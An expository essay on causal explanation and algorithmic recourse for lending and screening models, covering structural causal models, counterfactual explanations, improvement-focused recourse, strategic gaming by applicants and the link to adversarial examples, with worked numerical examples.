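The attribution question about a computer program is unusual among questions about the causes of an effect because it has a fairly definite answer. The possible causes form a finite list, since the program has access only to its inputs. The search can also stop at those inputs. Why the applicant's income was low is a separate, open-ended question, and we can establish how the program depended on the recorded figure without answering it.

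The third reason is that no one can observe both *Y*ₜ(*u*) and *Y*꜀(*u*) for the same unit, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. A pupil can't spend the same year on both a new arithmetic course and the old one, and a loan applicant can't both take the new job and keep the old one. One can get around the problem by assuming that a unit responds in the same way whenever it is tested, and that an earlier test does not affect a later one. These assumptions are risky for pupils and loan applicants, but safe for a deterministic program that keeps no memory of its earlier runs. The bank can therefore compare the same application with and without a feature.

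The definition also helps with features like race. Holland and his colleague Donald Rubin had a motto, "no causation without manipulation", and Holland concluded that attributes such as race and sex are never causes, because a person with a different value would no longer be the same unit. On this view, "She did well on the exam because she is a woman" reports only an association, while "She did well because her teacher coached her" can be a causal claim. One can accept the motto and still say that recorded race was a cause of the law student's predicted grade, because the unit in that test was the student's file rather than the student, and a file can have either value in its race field.

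Roughly speaking, attribution concerns the past, because it starts from a decision the bank has already made, and action concerns the future, because the applicant can affect only her next application. Gelman and Imbens, however, use "forward" and "reverse" for the order of reasoning, not the direction of time. For them, asking whether a named factor caused a past event is forward reasoning. In their terms, each run of the removal test answers a forward question about the program by showing what happens to this output if these features are removed. The search runs many such tests to answer one reverse question. Pretis (2023) describes a similar strategy for data about the world, in which he and Moritz Schwarz search for the effects of treatments when no one knows in advance who received them or when.

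### Explanations that can guide action

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, tries to define which explanations can guide action (XAI stands for explainable AI). He starts from Woodward's theory and adds that an explanation must say which variables people have to leave alone for it to hold. His main example is a bank that grants a loan if

income + 5 × savings − 225,000 > 0

In one example, the bank customers who rent a safety deposit box are those who have saved more than 1,000,000, so everyone in the data with a box gets a loan. A model trained on these data might predict approval from the box alone. The box would then be a cause of the model's prediction, but advising people to rent one would be absurd because the bank's decision does not depend on it.

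One applicant has an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000, of which 2,500 was her initial deposit. Her score is 25,000 too low. The direct effect of income on the score is 1, so with savings fixed she would need to earn just over 100,000. Its total effect is 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5, so if her savings rise with her income, just over 85,000 is enough. The difference matters if she finds a job that pays 90,000:

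| What changes | Income | Savings | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75,000 | 25,000 | −25,000 | Refused |
| Someone overwrites the recorded income | 90,000 | 25,000 | −10,000 | Refused |
| She takes the job and saves as before | 90,000 | 29,500 | 12,500 | Approved |
| She takes the job and spends the extra savings | 90,000 | 25,000 | −10,000 | Refused |

From a test on the file, she would conclude that the job is not worth taking, though taking it would get her the loan. Advice based on the total effect would also mislead her if she took it to mean that only her income mattered and spent the rest.

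Beckers deals with this in three definitions. A *sufficient explanation* consists of some variables with their values and a set *N* of protected variables. The values guarantee the outcome as long as nobody interferes with *N*, whatever happens to the remaining variables. A sufficient explanation is good if no other requires less, either by naming fewer variables or by protecting fewer.

A *counterfactual explanation* pairs two sufficient explanations, one for the outcome that occurred and one for a different outcome. The two differ only in the values of the explanatory variables, while certain other variables keep their actual values. For this applicant, the explanation is that her income was 75,000 rather than 85,000, given an initial deposit of 2,500 and provided that nobody interferes with her savings. (An income of 85,000 brings the score to exactly zero, so she needs slightly more.)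 The proviso is the useful addition, because she learns from it not to spend the money.

The third definition covers cases where no single change would have reversed the outcome. The value *x* rather than *x*′ is an *actual cause* if *x* is part of a good sufficient explanation and replacing it with *x*′ would not give an explanation at least as good. Suppose a richer applicant has an income of 250,000 and savings of 125,000. The bank would have approved her at any income, since her initial deposit of 50,000 was enough by itself. But her income was also enough by itself, and an income of 200,000 would not have been. Her having an income of 250,000 rather than 200,000 is therefore an actual cause of the approval. Knowing this is useful to her if she is thinking of moving to a job that pays 200,000 and spending her savings.

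The same definition excludes some explanations that are true but dangerous to act on. Suppose a fire in an office sets off the sprinklers, which put it out. The fire and the working sprinklers together guarantee that the building survives, so the fire is part of a good sufficient explanation of its survival. Someone could wrongly conclude from this explanation that lighting fires protects buildings. In Beckers's terms, the fire is not an actual cause, because the absence of a fire would have explained the survival better, without relying on the sprinklers.

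Beckers's definitions assume a complete and deterministic causal model of the applicant's world, which he admits is hard to come by. He offers a conceptual analysis, not a method for finding explanations. The applicant also can't learn from the definitions whether she can get the better-paid job. But they show how much one has to add to an attribution before it can guide action. The rule inside the bank's program doesn't include the link between income and savings or the list of things to leave alone.

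Beckers also proves that if no input affects any other, his notions of sufficiency become equivalent to one another, as do his notions of counterfactual dependence and his notions of causation. This result makes precise the assumption under which the two questions looked like one in the loan literature. He considers the standard counterfactual explanation of Wachter and colleagues suitable for explaining a model, but suitable for guiding action only when a person can hold everything else fixed, as the writer of a prompt sometimes can. His description of feature attribution as purely associational is less fair, because the removal test is causal in Woodward's sense, though it intervenes on the program.

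### What the objection gets right

The manipulability theorists are right that knowing a cause is useful to someone who wants to act. A program responds only to its inputs, so the applicant can change its output only by changing at least one of them. Knowing which inputs mattered gives her somewhere to start. Gelman and Imbens quote a corporate statistician, Kaiser Fung, who gives an example from business. When a company's sales suddenly fall, its managers want to know why. Perhaps viewers disliked a television advertisement, or the coupons went out late, or the emails never arrived. The managers can eliminate possibilities until only a few plausible causes remain. They can also start with a possible cause and measure its effect, by varying the company's spending from region to region to see what each kind of advertising does for sales.

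Attribution is more useful for suggesting which inputs to change than for ruling inputs out. If the Lending Club applicant who wanted $28,000 had seen only the explanation that named her income, she might have thought it pointless to ask for a smaller loan, even though an average-sized one would have been approved.

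## Why can acting on an explanation fail to produce the output it promised?

A counterfactual explanation describes an application that the bank's program would have approved. The applicant has to make that application true before she can submit it. She changes something in her life, other things change along with it, and months or years later she fills in a new form. Whether she gets the loan depends on what the new form contains and how the program evaluates applications by then.

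### Structural causal models

To predict what the new form will contain, one needs a structural causal model of her circumstances. Each of its equations computes one variable from its direct causes, which researchers call its *parents*, and from a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves out. The bank customer in Beckers's example comes from earlier work by Karimi and colleagues, who used two equations:

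salary = *U*₁

savings = 0.3 × salary + *U*₂

People in this example save 30% of their salary, and *U*₂ covers anything else that affects their savings, such as an inheritance. The equations work in one direction only. A higher salary raises savings, but increasing someone's savings with a gift of money doesn't raise their salary. Drawing an arrow from each parent to the variables it affects produces a causal graph. A variable's *descendants* are all the variables reachable from it by following the arrows, so savings is a descendant of salary.

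The *do-operator* represents an action. Writing do(savings = 30,000) means replacing the equation for savings with the constant 30,000 and leaving the other equations alone. This differs from observing that someone has $30,000 in savings, which is evidence about their salary because people with large savings tend to have high salaries. Setting savings to $30,000 provides no such evidence, since a customer whose aunt gives her $5,000 earns the same as before.

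With a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000, this customer is $25,000 short of the $225,000 that the bank requires for salary + 5 × savings. To work out what would happen if she earned $85,000, Karimi and colleagues follow three steps devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. *Abduction* recovers the noise terms from her present circumstances. Thirty per cent of her salary is $22,500, so *U*₂ is the remaining $2,500.
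2. *Action* replaces the equation for salary with salary = 85,000.
3. *Prediction* recomputes everything else. Her savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000, and the total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, so she gets the loan.

### Asking too much, and asking too little

A search for nearby approved profiles ignores the link between salary and savings. The second and third rows below are the profiles it finds, and the last two are what happens when she changes her salary and goes on saving as before:

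| | Salary | Savings | Salary + 5 × savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present situation | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Explanation that names salary | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
| Explanation that names savings | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |
| She earns $100,000 | $100,000 | $32,500 | $262,500 |
| She earns $85,000 | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |

If she follows the explanation that names salary, she gets the loan. The only problem is that she looks for a raise of $25,000 when $10,000 would have been enough.

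An explanation can also recommend too small a change. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers choosing where to put a rice paddy to get a better yield. An explanation might show that the predicted yield would have been higher at a greater altitude. But temperature, which also affects the yield, falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of height. The farmers could move uphill and find that the prediction has not changed.

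Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give a case of this kind with numbers. A lender approves anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1, on a standardised scale. An applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5, so he is 0.5 short, and the explanation tells him to earn 0.5 more. But people who earn more also spend more. If he spends a share *α* of any extra income, a raise of *δ* improves his margin by only (1 − *α*)*δ*, and he needs a raise of

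*δ* = 0.5 / (1 − *α*)

| Share of extra income spent | Margin after a raise of 0.5 | Raise he needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 1 or more | 0.50 or less | No raise is enough |

The explanation is right only in the first row. In the last row, he could get raises for the rest of his career and never qualify, even though the lender would have approved a file with a higher income and the same spending.

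### The guarantee and its condition

Karimi and colleagues trace these failures to two assumptions in earlier work on recourse. The first is that a person who acts on each difference between their profile and the nearest approved profile will end up with that approved profile. The second is that a more distant profile always takes more effort to reach.

The first assumption holds if no feature affects any other. It also holds if the person keeps the other features from changing, but then the second assumption may fail. The rice farmers could keep the temperature constant by building a greenhouse, but a measure of distance between profiles would not include the cost of building it, because the temperature is the same in both.

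Their Proposition 3.1 gives the exact condition. Suppose someone acts only on the features that differ between her profile and the nearest approved one. This guarantees, in general, that she reaches that profile if and only if the features she acts on have no descendants (other than features she also sets herself). The reason is visible in the formula for her new profile, which applies when each noise term is simply added on, as *U*₂ is for savings. If she acts on feature *i*, its new value is

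*xᵢ* + *δᵢ*

where *δᵢ* is the change in the explanation. If she doesn't act on it, its new value is

*xᵢ* + *fᵢ*(new values of its parents) − *fᵢ*(old values of its parents)

where *fᵢ* is the part of the equation that depends on the parents. If nothing she changed has a descendant, the parents of every other feature keep their old values. The last two terms then cancel, and only the changes in the explanation remain. If there is a descendant, at least one of its parents has moved, so it will normally move as well and the new profile will differ from the promised one. The words "in general" set aside rare equations that are flat at the relevant point, so that a parent can change without any effect.

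The proposition explains why advising the bank customer to reach $30,000 in savings was safe: no other feature in the model depends on savings. Salary has a descendant, so the advice about salary came with no guarantee, though it happened to work. A lender who wanted to give only guaranteed advice could restrict it to features without descendants, but Karimi and colleagues object that this would needlessly limit people. The customer, for example, would not be told that a better-paid job could get her the loan.

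### Searching for actions instead of profiles

Their alternative is to search directly for the cheapest set of interventions that changes the output:

minimise cost(*A*; *x*) subject to *f*(*x*ᴬ) ≠ *f*(*x*), where *x*ᴬ = *F*ᴬ(*F*⁻¹(*x*))

Here *A* is a set of interventions, *F*⁻¹ recovers the noise terms from her profile, and *F*ᴬ recomputes the profile from the altered equations. The actions must also be feasible and the resulting profile plausible. If acting on the nearest counterfactual is feasible and works, the solution never costs more than that action, because the search includes it.

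Karimi and colleagues tried this on German credit records, using equations fitted by linear regression. The model rated a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months as a risky customer. The nearest counterfactual was the same man at 38, so acting on it meant waiting six years. The intervention that took the least effort, by the researchers' measure, was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which the fitted equations predicted would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. It took 42% less effort than waiting six years. Over 50 applicants, acting on the nearest counterfactual took on average 39% more effort than the least-effort intervention when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. Nobody carried out any of these actions, so these comparisons depend on the fitted equations being accurate.

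A causal model can also represent the difference between what a person can do and what can happen to her. She can't set her credit score directly, but it may rise when her salary does. A search that bans changes to the score would leave out this effect, and one that allows them might return a 40-point increase as a recommendation. Actions also differ in whether they override a variable's existing causes. The do-operator cuts a variable off from its direct causes, as a greenhouse makes temperature independent of altitude. But someone who borrows from her family to increase her bank balance will presumably go on saving from her salary, so it is better to add the loan to the existing equation for her balance than to replace the equation.

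### When nobody knows the causal model

The approach of Karimi and colleagues requires the true causal graph and equations. They call this its primary limitation and add that it affects any method that recommends actions in the real world. A method without a causal model has the same problem, because it in effect assumes that the features are independent.

More data can't entirely solve it. Plečko and colleagues give two models that no data can tell apart. One can read *X* as whether someone took a training course (1 for yes, 0 for no) and *W* as a test score, with a score of at least 1 needed for approval. The noise *U* follows a normal distribution around zero. For people who did not take the course, *W* = *U* in both models. For those who did, the models differ:

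- In the first, *W* = 1 + *U*, so the course adds one point to everyone's score.
- In the second, *W* = 1 − *U*, so the course helps weak candidates a lot and can harm the strongest.

Because *U* and −*U* have the same distribution, the two models produce identical statistics, even in a randomised experiment. But a person who scored 0.5 without the course would score 1.5 with it and be approved in the first model, while in the second she would stay at 0.5. Finding out which model is right would require observing the same person with and without the course in otherwise identical circumstances, which is impossible because of Holland's fundamental problem.

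In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) generalized a similar example. They showed that if the features a person acts on affect other features, recourse can't in general be guaranteed without the true equations, whatever the amount or type of data. They therefore aim for a high probability of success, and offer two ways of estimating it when the graph is known. The first assumes additive Gaussian noise, averages over many equations that fit the data, and uses a larger safety margin where those equations disagree. The second assumes nothing about the form of the equations and estimates the average effect of an action on similar people. In the training example, that average is the same under both models. Half of those who take the course reach a score of 1, but the candidate who scored 0.5 still doesn't know whether she would be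 one of them.

The causal graph is often uncertain too. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) describes a mortgage applicant whose savings and debt are related. The data fit equally well whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each graph leads to a refusal under the other, while a slightly harder one, which sets both savings and debt, works under both. Graphs that imply the same statistical independences form a *Markov equivalence class*, and observational data normally cannot show which graph in the class is correct.

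Li and colleagues wrote one algorithm that looks for an action that works under every graph in the class, and another that accepts an action if it works under a chosen share of them. They tested both on simulated people, for whom they knew the true model. With 20 variables and 20 possible graphs, the results for 1,000 people were:

| | Must work under all graphs | Must work under 80% of graphs |
|---|---|---|
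| People who received a recommendation | 341 | 436 |
| Recommendations that really worked | 251 | 184 |

Relaxing the requirement produced more recommendations but fewer successes. An action that has to work under only 80% of the 20 graphs can fail under four of them, and the true graph may be one of those four. All 436 relaxed recommendations passed a fresh check against the fitted models, so a lender who didn't know the truth would have had no warning that more than half would fail.

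The strict rule, however, may leave people with no advice. In a simulated loan problem with four possible graphs, it found an action for 94% of applicants when they could increase their savings directly, and for 20% when they could not. With eight possible graphs, the second figure fell to 2%. Li and colleagues also prove that sometimes no search could do better. If a person can change only one feature, and the data don't show whether that feature causes the one the classifier uses or results from it, no action works under both graphs.

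### Between the advice and the next application

The three steps assume that a person's noise terms stay the same, but Plečko and colleagues point out that someone who tries again does so in new circumstances. In their example, a student fails an exam and hears that she should go to office hours before the retake. Her score is

*T* = *X* + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

where *X* is 1 if she attends and 0 if she doesn't, the other terms are standardised, and the pass mark is 1. Her first score was 0 without office hours. If everything else stayed the same, attending would bring her to exactly 1, and she would pass. But only her ability carries over to the retake. If her stress and sleep in the two weeks before it are drawn afresh from the usual range, her chance of passing is one half. If students are typically more stressed and sleep worse before a retake (by one standard deviation each),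 the same calculation gives about 14%.

They suggest collecting data on the same people before and after they act, which would show how much carries over. This would address the weakness of most research on recourse, which tests recommendations against a model of what people's actions would do.

An action can also fail because circumstances change while the person is carrying it out. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, whom a lender turns down and advises to get a degree. The degree will take several years, and meanwhile inflation and other trends will change what her salary and debts amount to. They show that recommendations can fail over time, even with a causal model and a built-in safety margin, unless the world is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change. In their simulations, recommendations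 failed more often when the trend was stronger. They kept the classifier fixed, so changes in people's circumstances were enough to cause the failures. Their own method plans for the date when the action will take effect, but it needs a reasonable forecast of the trend.

People may also follow advice only roughly. The nearest counterfactual is especially likely to fail when they do, because it lies right at the boundary of approval. In *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) added small random errors to recommended profiles for three data sets. After a single error, profiles from the method of Wachter and colleagues failed 47% to 50% of the time, about as often as expected for a point on the boundary. When Xuan and colleagues divided each recommendation into steps and added an error at every step, with larger errors for larger steps, the failure rate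 rose to between 67% and 75%.

Xuan and colleagues' own method plans a sequence of steps and looks for an end point well inside the approved region. When errors accumulated, it failed between 1% and 23% of the time. But on the German credit data it found a recommendation for only 71% of people, while the older method found one for everybody. The researchers chose the size of the errors, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the failure rates.

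### What the lender doesn't know about the applicant

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines what must be true for such explanations to be useful. One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. "Increase your income" could mean finding a new job, asking for a raise or working longer hours, and each affects the rest of the application differently. A loan applicant who changes jobs may still be refused because her length of employment is now shorter. If she waits for a raise instead, her length of employment grows, and a smaller increase in income may be enough. She may not know that length of employment matters, since the explanation lists only what to change. People can also change a feature in ways the lender did not have in mind, which raises the separate question of whether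 anything besides the output has improved.

Another assumption is that different features can be compared on a single scale. To find the nearest profile, a program needs a figure for how much income is equivalent to a year of employment, and this usually comes from the spread of values in the training data. The figure might be $5,000 in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders could give the same person different advice. Neither figure measures how hard the change would be for her. The same criticism applies to Karimi and colleagues, who divided each change by the range of that feature in the data and estimated that raising savings by $5,000 would be about twice as hard for their bank customer as raising her salary by $10,000. A frugal customer whose employer rarely gives raises would probably find the salary increase harder.

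Explanations also treat features as if they mattered only to the decision at hand. An applicant who is about to take a job with better health insurance is unlikely to turn it down because a lender wants longer employment. A higher income would help her in many other ways, so it may be worth pursuing even if the lender's program ranks it as the more distant option.

The last assumption is that the model is well behaved and stays the same. Lenders routinely retrain their models, sometimes because borrowers have changed their behaviour in response to earlier explanations. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) models this feedback and gives conditions under which retraining stabilises, though it too assumes a known causal model. Wachter and colleagues proposed, as a legal remedy, treating the explanation as a promise that the lender must keep even if the model has changed. That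 would protect an applicant who reaches the stated profile, but not one whose other features changed along the way.

Even if a model stays the same, it can penalise people who make only part of a suggested change or go beyond it. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in their job but not those with five or more. Loan decisions are also rarely just yes or no, so an applicant who learns how to qualify at a high interest rate may not realise that a lower rate was possible, or that it would have required different changes.

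The lender could give better advice if it knew about her health, her family and her plans, but Barocas and colleagues think collecting this information would be a privacy disaster. They call this an autonomy paradox, because an explanation meant to give people more control over their lives would require them to reveal more about themselves.

A more modest approach is to ask people what they can change. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that applicants mark the features they cannot act on and rank or score the others by difficulty before the system makes a recommendation. The researchers simulated such limits for a loan problem with four features that people can normally change: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. They compared an exact search, which was given the true causal model and could return only plausible profiles,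 with a faster method that learned from data to make recommendations and favoured plausible profiles without requiring them. A profile counted as plausible if it was at least as likely, given the data, as the person's original one.

| Features a person can change | Exact search: success rate | Learned method: success rate | Learned method: plausible profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 100% | 89% |
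| 3 | 80% | 99.5% | 69% |
| 2 | 54% | 99% | 48% |
| 1 | 22% | 84% | 26% |

When people could change only one feature, the exact search failed for nearly four in five of them, even with perfect causal knowledge, which real lenders lack. The learned method kept finding profiles that the classifier would approve, but most were unlike those of real applicants. The average effort required by successful recommendations rose only a little as the limits tightened, so an evaluation based on effort alone would have missed most of these problems.

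Stating a preference helped only partly, because the system could still recommend changing a feature that people had said was difficult but not impossible to change. Budde and colleagues also found that accounting for personal limits can reveal differences between social groups in how much effort the advice takes and how plausible it is. A system that assumes everyone can change the same things would hide these differences.

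## If an action changes the output, has it changed what the output is about?

Following advice can also produce the promised output without changing the outcome that the output is meant to predict. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* mentions borrowers who open dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit scores. The lender's program may then approve them, though they are no more likely to repay than before.

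Getting the favourable output is called *acceptance*. *Improvement* means changing the real condition that the output is supposed to predict, such as the ability to repay. An action that brings acceptance without improvement *games* the predictor. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, illustrate the difference with a hospital that wants to keep out visitors who have Covid. For visitors without a recent test certificate, a model predicts infection from their vaccination status and symptoms. A visitor who was turned away could get in by taking cough drops to stop their cough, but this would not change whether they were infected.

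Both a standard counterfactual explanation and the causal recourse of Karimi and colleagues could recommend the cough drops, because the infection itself is not a factor in either search.

### A cause, an outcome and a symptom

König and colleagues give equations for a small version of the hospital. Half the visitors are vaccinated. Of the vaccinated, 91% are free of Covid, against 9% of the unvaccinated. Of those free of Covid, 95% have no symptoms, against 5% of the infected. For 20,000 visitors, these rates give the following expected numbers:

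| | Visitors | Free of Covid | Share free of Covid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated, no symptoms | 8,690 | 8,645 | 99.5% |
| Vaccinated, symptoms | 1,310 | 455 | 35% |
| Unvaccinated, no symptoms | 1,310 | 855 | 65% |
| Unvaccinated, symptoms | 8,690 | 45 | 0.5% |

The model admits anyone who is more likely than not to be free of Covid, which here means everyone without symptoms. It is right about 95% of visitors. It turns away 10,000 people, of whom 9,500 are infected.

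In the example, getting vaccinated takes five times as much effort as suppressing symptoms, so both standard methods recommend the cough drops. If all 10,000 follow this advice, the model admits all of them but is right about only 500.

Suppose the hospital adds these return visits to its original data and refits the model. The records now contain 10,000 unvaccinated people without symptoms, of whom only 900 are free of Covid, so the new model turns away the unvaccinated whether or not they cough. The cough drops still work for the 1,310 people who were already vaccinated. But the new model also turns away the 1,310 unvaccinated visitors who never had symptoms, although most of them are healthy and none used cough drops to get in. König and colleagues saw the same change when they refitted a logistic regression to simulated visits.

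Vaccination would have changed the outcome itself. According to the equations, if the 8,690 unvaccinated visitors with symptoms had got vaccinated, all but 45 would have been free of Covid. (The equations are crude, and the 45 are people whom the vaccine makes ill.)

### Why a model relies on symptoms

Training a model for accuracy does not favor the causes of an outcome over its effects. In the hospital, symptoms alone, which are an effect, would give the right answer for 95% of visitors, while vaccination alone, which is a cause, would give it for 91%. If the hospital ignored symptoms to prevent gaming, its error rate would rise from 5% to 9% among visitors who weren't trying to game the system.

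Some features predict an outcome without causing it or resulting from it. König and colleagues imagine a model that predicts Covid risk from a person's country of origin, because people from different countries have had different vaccines. They also mention keywords on a CV, which may correlate with being qualified, although adding them doesn't make anyone more qualified.

### Searching for improvement instead

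*Improvement-focused causal recourse* replaces the prediction with the outcome as the target of the search. Let *Y* be 1 if the outcome is favourable. For a person with features *x*, the *improvement confidence* of an action *a* is

*γ*(*a*) = P(*Y* = 1 after the action | do(*a*), *x*)

and the search is

minimise cost(*a*; *x*) subject to *γ*(*a*) ≥ the chosen target, such as 95%.

Only causes of *Y* can change *Y*, so if every action costs something, the search never recommends cough drops.

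Computing *γ* for one individual requires a structural causal model that includes the outcome. With only the causal graph, one can estimate *γ* for the group of people who share the features that the action cannot affect, provided there are no unobserved common causes. A visitor could learn how well vaccination works for people with her postcode, but the estimate would ignore the information in her symptoms.

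Improvement leads to acceptance only if the model recognises it. The condition is that the model's average score after the action equals *γ*. If the model accepts scores above a threshold *t*, the probability of acceptance is then at least

(*γ* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

To prove the bound, let *η* be the probability of acceptance. Accepted people have scores of at most 1, and rejected people have scores of at most *t*, so the average score *γ* can't exceed *η* + (1 − *η*)*t*. Rearranging gives the bound. With a threshold of 0.5, a 95% chance of improvement guarantees at least a 90% chance of acceptance, while a 75% chance of improvement guarantees only 50%.

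For the group estimate, the best ordinary predictor meets the condition if there are no unobserved common causes and the training data included profiles like the new ones. Acting on a cause doesn't change what the symptoms indicate. For example, a newly vaccinated person without a cough is as likely to be healthy as any other vaccinated person without a cough.

The individual estimate can fail the condition because it uses the person's old features, while the model receives only the new ones. König and colleagues therefore propose a separate predictor for people who reapply, based on their old features, their new features and the action they took. To build it, a lender would need to keep the old application and know the full causal model.

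### How the methods compare

The researchers compared the three methods on four simulated data sets, with 200 people in each of ten runs. The results below are for the individual versions of both causal methods with a target of 95%. "Accepted after refit" means accepted by other models of similar accuracy trained on the same data.

| Data and method | Improved | Accepted | Accepted after refit | Average cost |
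|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three causes** | | | | |
| Counterfactual explanation | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.08 |
| Causal recourse | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.44 |
| Improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |
| **Two causes, one effect** | | | | |
| Counterfactual explanation | 17% | 98% | 67% | 2.28 |
| Causal recourse | 23% | 100% | 73% | 2.18 |
| Improvement-focused | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3.32 |
| **Programming skill** | | | | |
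| Counterfactual explanation | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| **Covid screening** | | | | |
| Counterfactual explanation | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.54 |
| Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

In the programming data, the two standard methods recommended only that people tune their profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Steps such as adding more commits (saved changes) made nobody a better programmer. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or more experience. Its assigned cost was about a hundred times that of causal recourse, but the researchers set the costs themselves, so the size of the gap means little.

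The result for the first data set is more surprising. Every feature in it causes the outcome, so gaming is impossible, yet fewer than half of the people who followed standard advice improved. The search for changes to recommend stops as soon as the predicted chance of a good outcome passes 50%, so people who make only those changes have roughly even odds.

König and colleagues conclude that other models are unlikely to accept people who follow the standard advice. This conclusion is too strong for the Covid data, where refitted models accepted nearly everyone who had followed it. But all of these refits used the original data, and refitting after people have acted would be a harder test.

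König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, using a college admissions setting based on real grades. After the model was refitted on a mix of old and new data, acceptance fell by nearly 80% for counterfactual explanations and causal recourse but did not change for improvement-focused recourse. The researchers chose costs that made it attractive to act on effects, so the experiment shows what happens when people game a model, not how often they would.

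They also found that acting on causes is not always safe. In one example, a company invites applicants to interview if they have at least a 50% chance of being qualified. Of those with a degree, 55% are qualified, so the company invites them all. It rejects only people with neither a degree nor any GitHub activity, none of whom are qualified. If these people get a degree, 18% of them become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the data, the qualified share of degree holders drops to about 43%, and the refitted model rejects everyone with a degree. A method that required each person to have a high chance of improving would never have recommended the degree to them, but one that relied on the degree's average effect might have.

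### Designing incentives takes causal knowledge

Instead of giving advice, one could try to design the model so that people have to improve to get a better output. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, prove that this requires the same kind of causal knowledge as giving advice. In their example, a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. This policy encourages improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but it encourages gaming if better engineers simply contribute more.

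Their proof imagines a procedure that can always solve the design problem. Given data and the costs of changing each feature, it either returns a model that makes people improve on average or reports that none exists. Now take two variables, *A* and *B*, that are directly linked in a causal graph, without knowing which causes which:

1. Treat *B* as the outcome, and set the costs so that people can afford to change only *A*.
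2. If *A* causes *B*, some change to *A* raises *B*, so a model that rewards this change exists and the procedure must return a suitable model.
3. If *B* causes *A*, no change to *A* can affect *B*, so the procedure must report failure.

The answer therefore shows the arrow's direction, and repeating the test for every link gives the direction of every arrow in the graph. Observational data generally isn't enough to determine these directions, so anyone who can reliably design good incentives must have causal knowledge from somewhere else. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise its effect on average, which is true for a broad class of models but not all.

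Miller and colleagues stress that good incentives are still possible despite this result, since researchers can learn causes from experiments. A model also doesn't have to use only causes. They construct a case where the model uses only an effect and people still improve, because changing the cause and the effect together is easier than changing the effect alone. A well-supervised exam works in much the same way. The score is an effect of what students know, but students have reason to study because studying is easier than cheating.

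### The same search can find a trick

Gaming resembles a problem from computer security. An *adversarial example* is an input, usually very close to an ordinary one, that a model gets wrong, such as a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labels a rifle. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out that researchers find both by solving the same problem:

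minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) + *λ* · *d*′(*f*(*x*′), *y*′)

This is a looser form of the search for the nearest alternative. Here *d*′ measures how far the output is from the desired one, *y*′, and *λ* sets the balance between the two distances. In his loan example, the search might find that an applicant would succeed if her salary were €5,000 higher and she had one fewer loan. It might also find that she would succeed if she claimed to have two more pets than she does, a claim the bank probably won't check.

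Wachter and colleagues had called an adversarial example a counterfactual by a different name. Freiesleben disagrees, because an adversarial example has to be misclassified and a counterfactual does not. He imagines a classifier that is never wrong. It still has counterfactuals, since one could find the nearest input that it classifies differently, but it has no adversarial examples because nothing can fool it. He adds that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough, though he considers this difference smaller.

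The formula doesn't refer to the true outcome, so the search can't distinguish a useful explanation from an adversarial example, an input that merely fools the model. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identified conditions under which popular methods for finding counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent. Freiesleben argues that images have so many pixels that the nearest input with a different label is usually unlike anything in the training data, and models are unreliable on such inputs. The problem is smaller for tables with a few meaningful columns.

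His definition attaches the true label to the input, so it needs some care when applied to gaming. Two unvaccinated hospital visitors can show no symptoms, one because she is healthy and the other because she took cough drops. The model receives the same input for both and is right about only one of them. Whether an accepted profile is a misclassification can therefore depend on how the person reached it.

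### Is acceptance without improvement ever justified?

Of the 10,000 visitors the hospital turned away, 500 were free of Covid. They had nothing to improve, and for them the cough drops correct a wrong decision. A person may also face a model that should not be judging her at all, or one that judges her by her country of origin. König and colleagues accept that gaming may be justified when a predictor does a morally questionable task. Miller and colleagues note that "gaming" usually means bad from the operator's point of view, and they cite work by Jenna Burrell and others arguing that people can legitimately control a decision rule whether or not they improve.

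The objection is that the advice goes to everyone the model rejects, including the other 9,500, who are infected. If the hospital guarantees entry to anyone who stops coughing, it makes what König and colleagues call a "binding commitment to misclassification". If it guarantees nothing, people may make the effort to stop coughing and then find that the model has changed.

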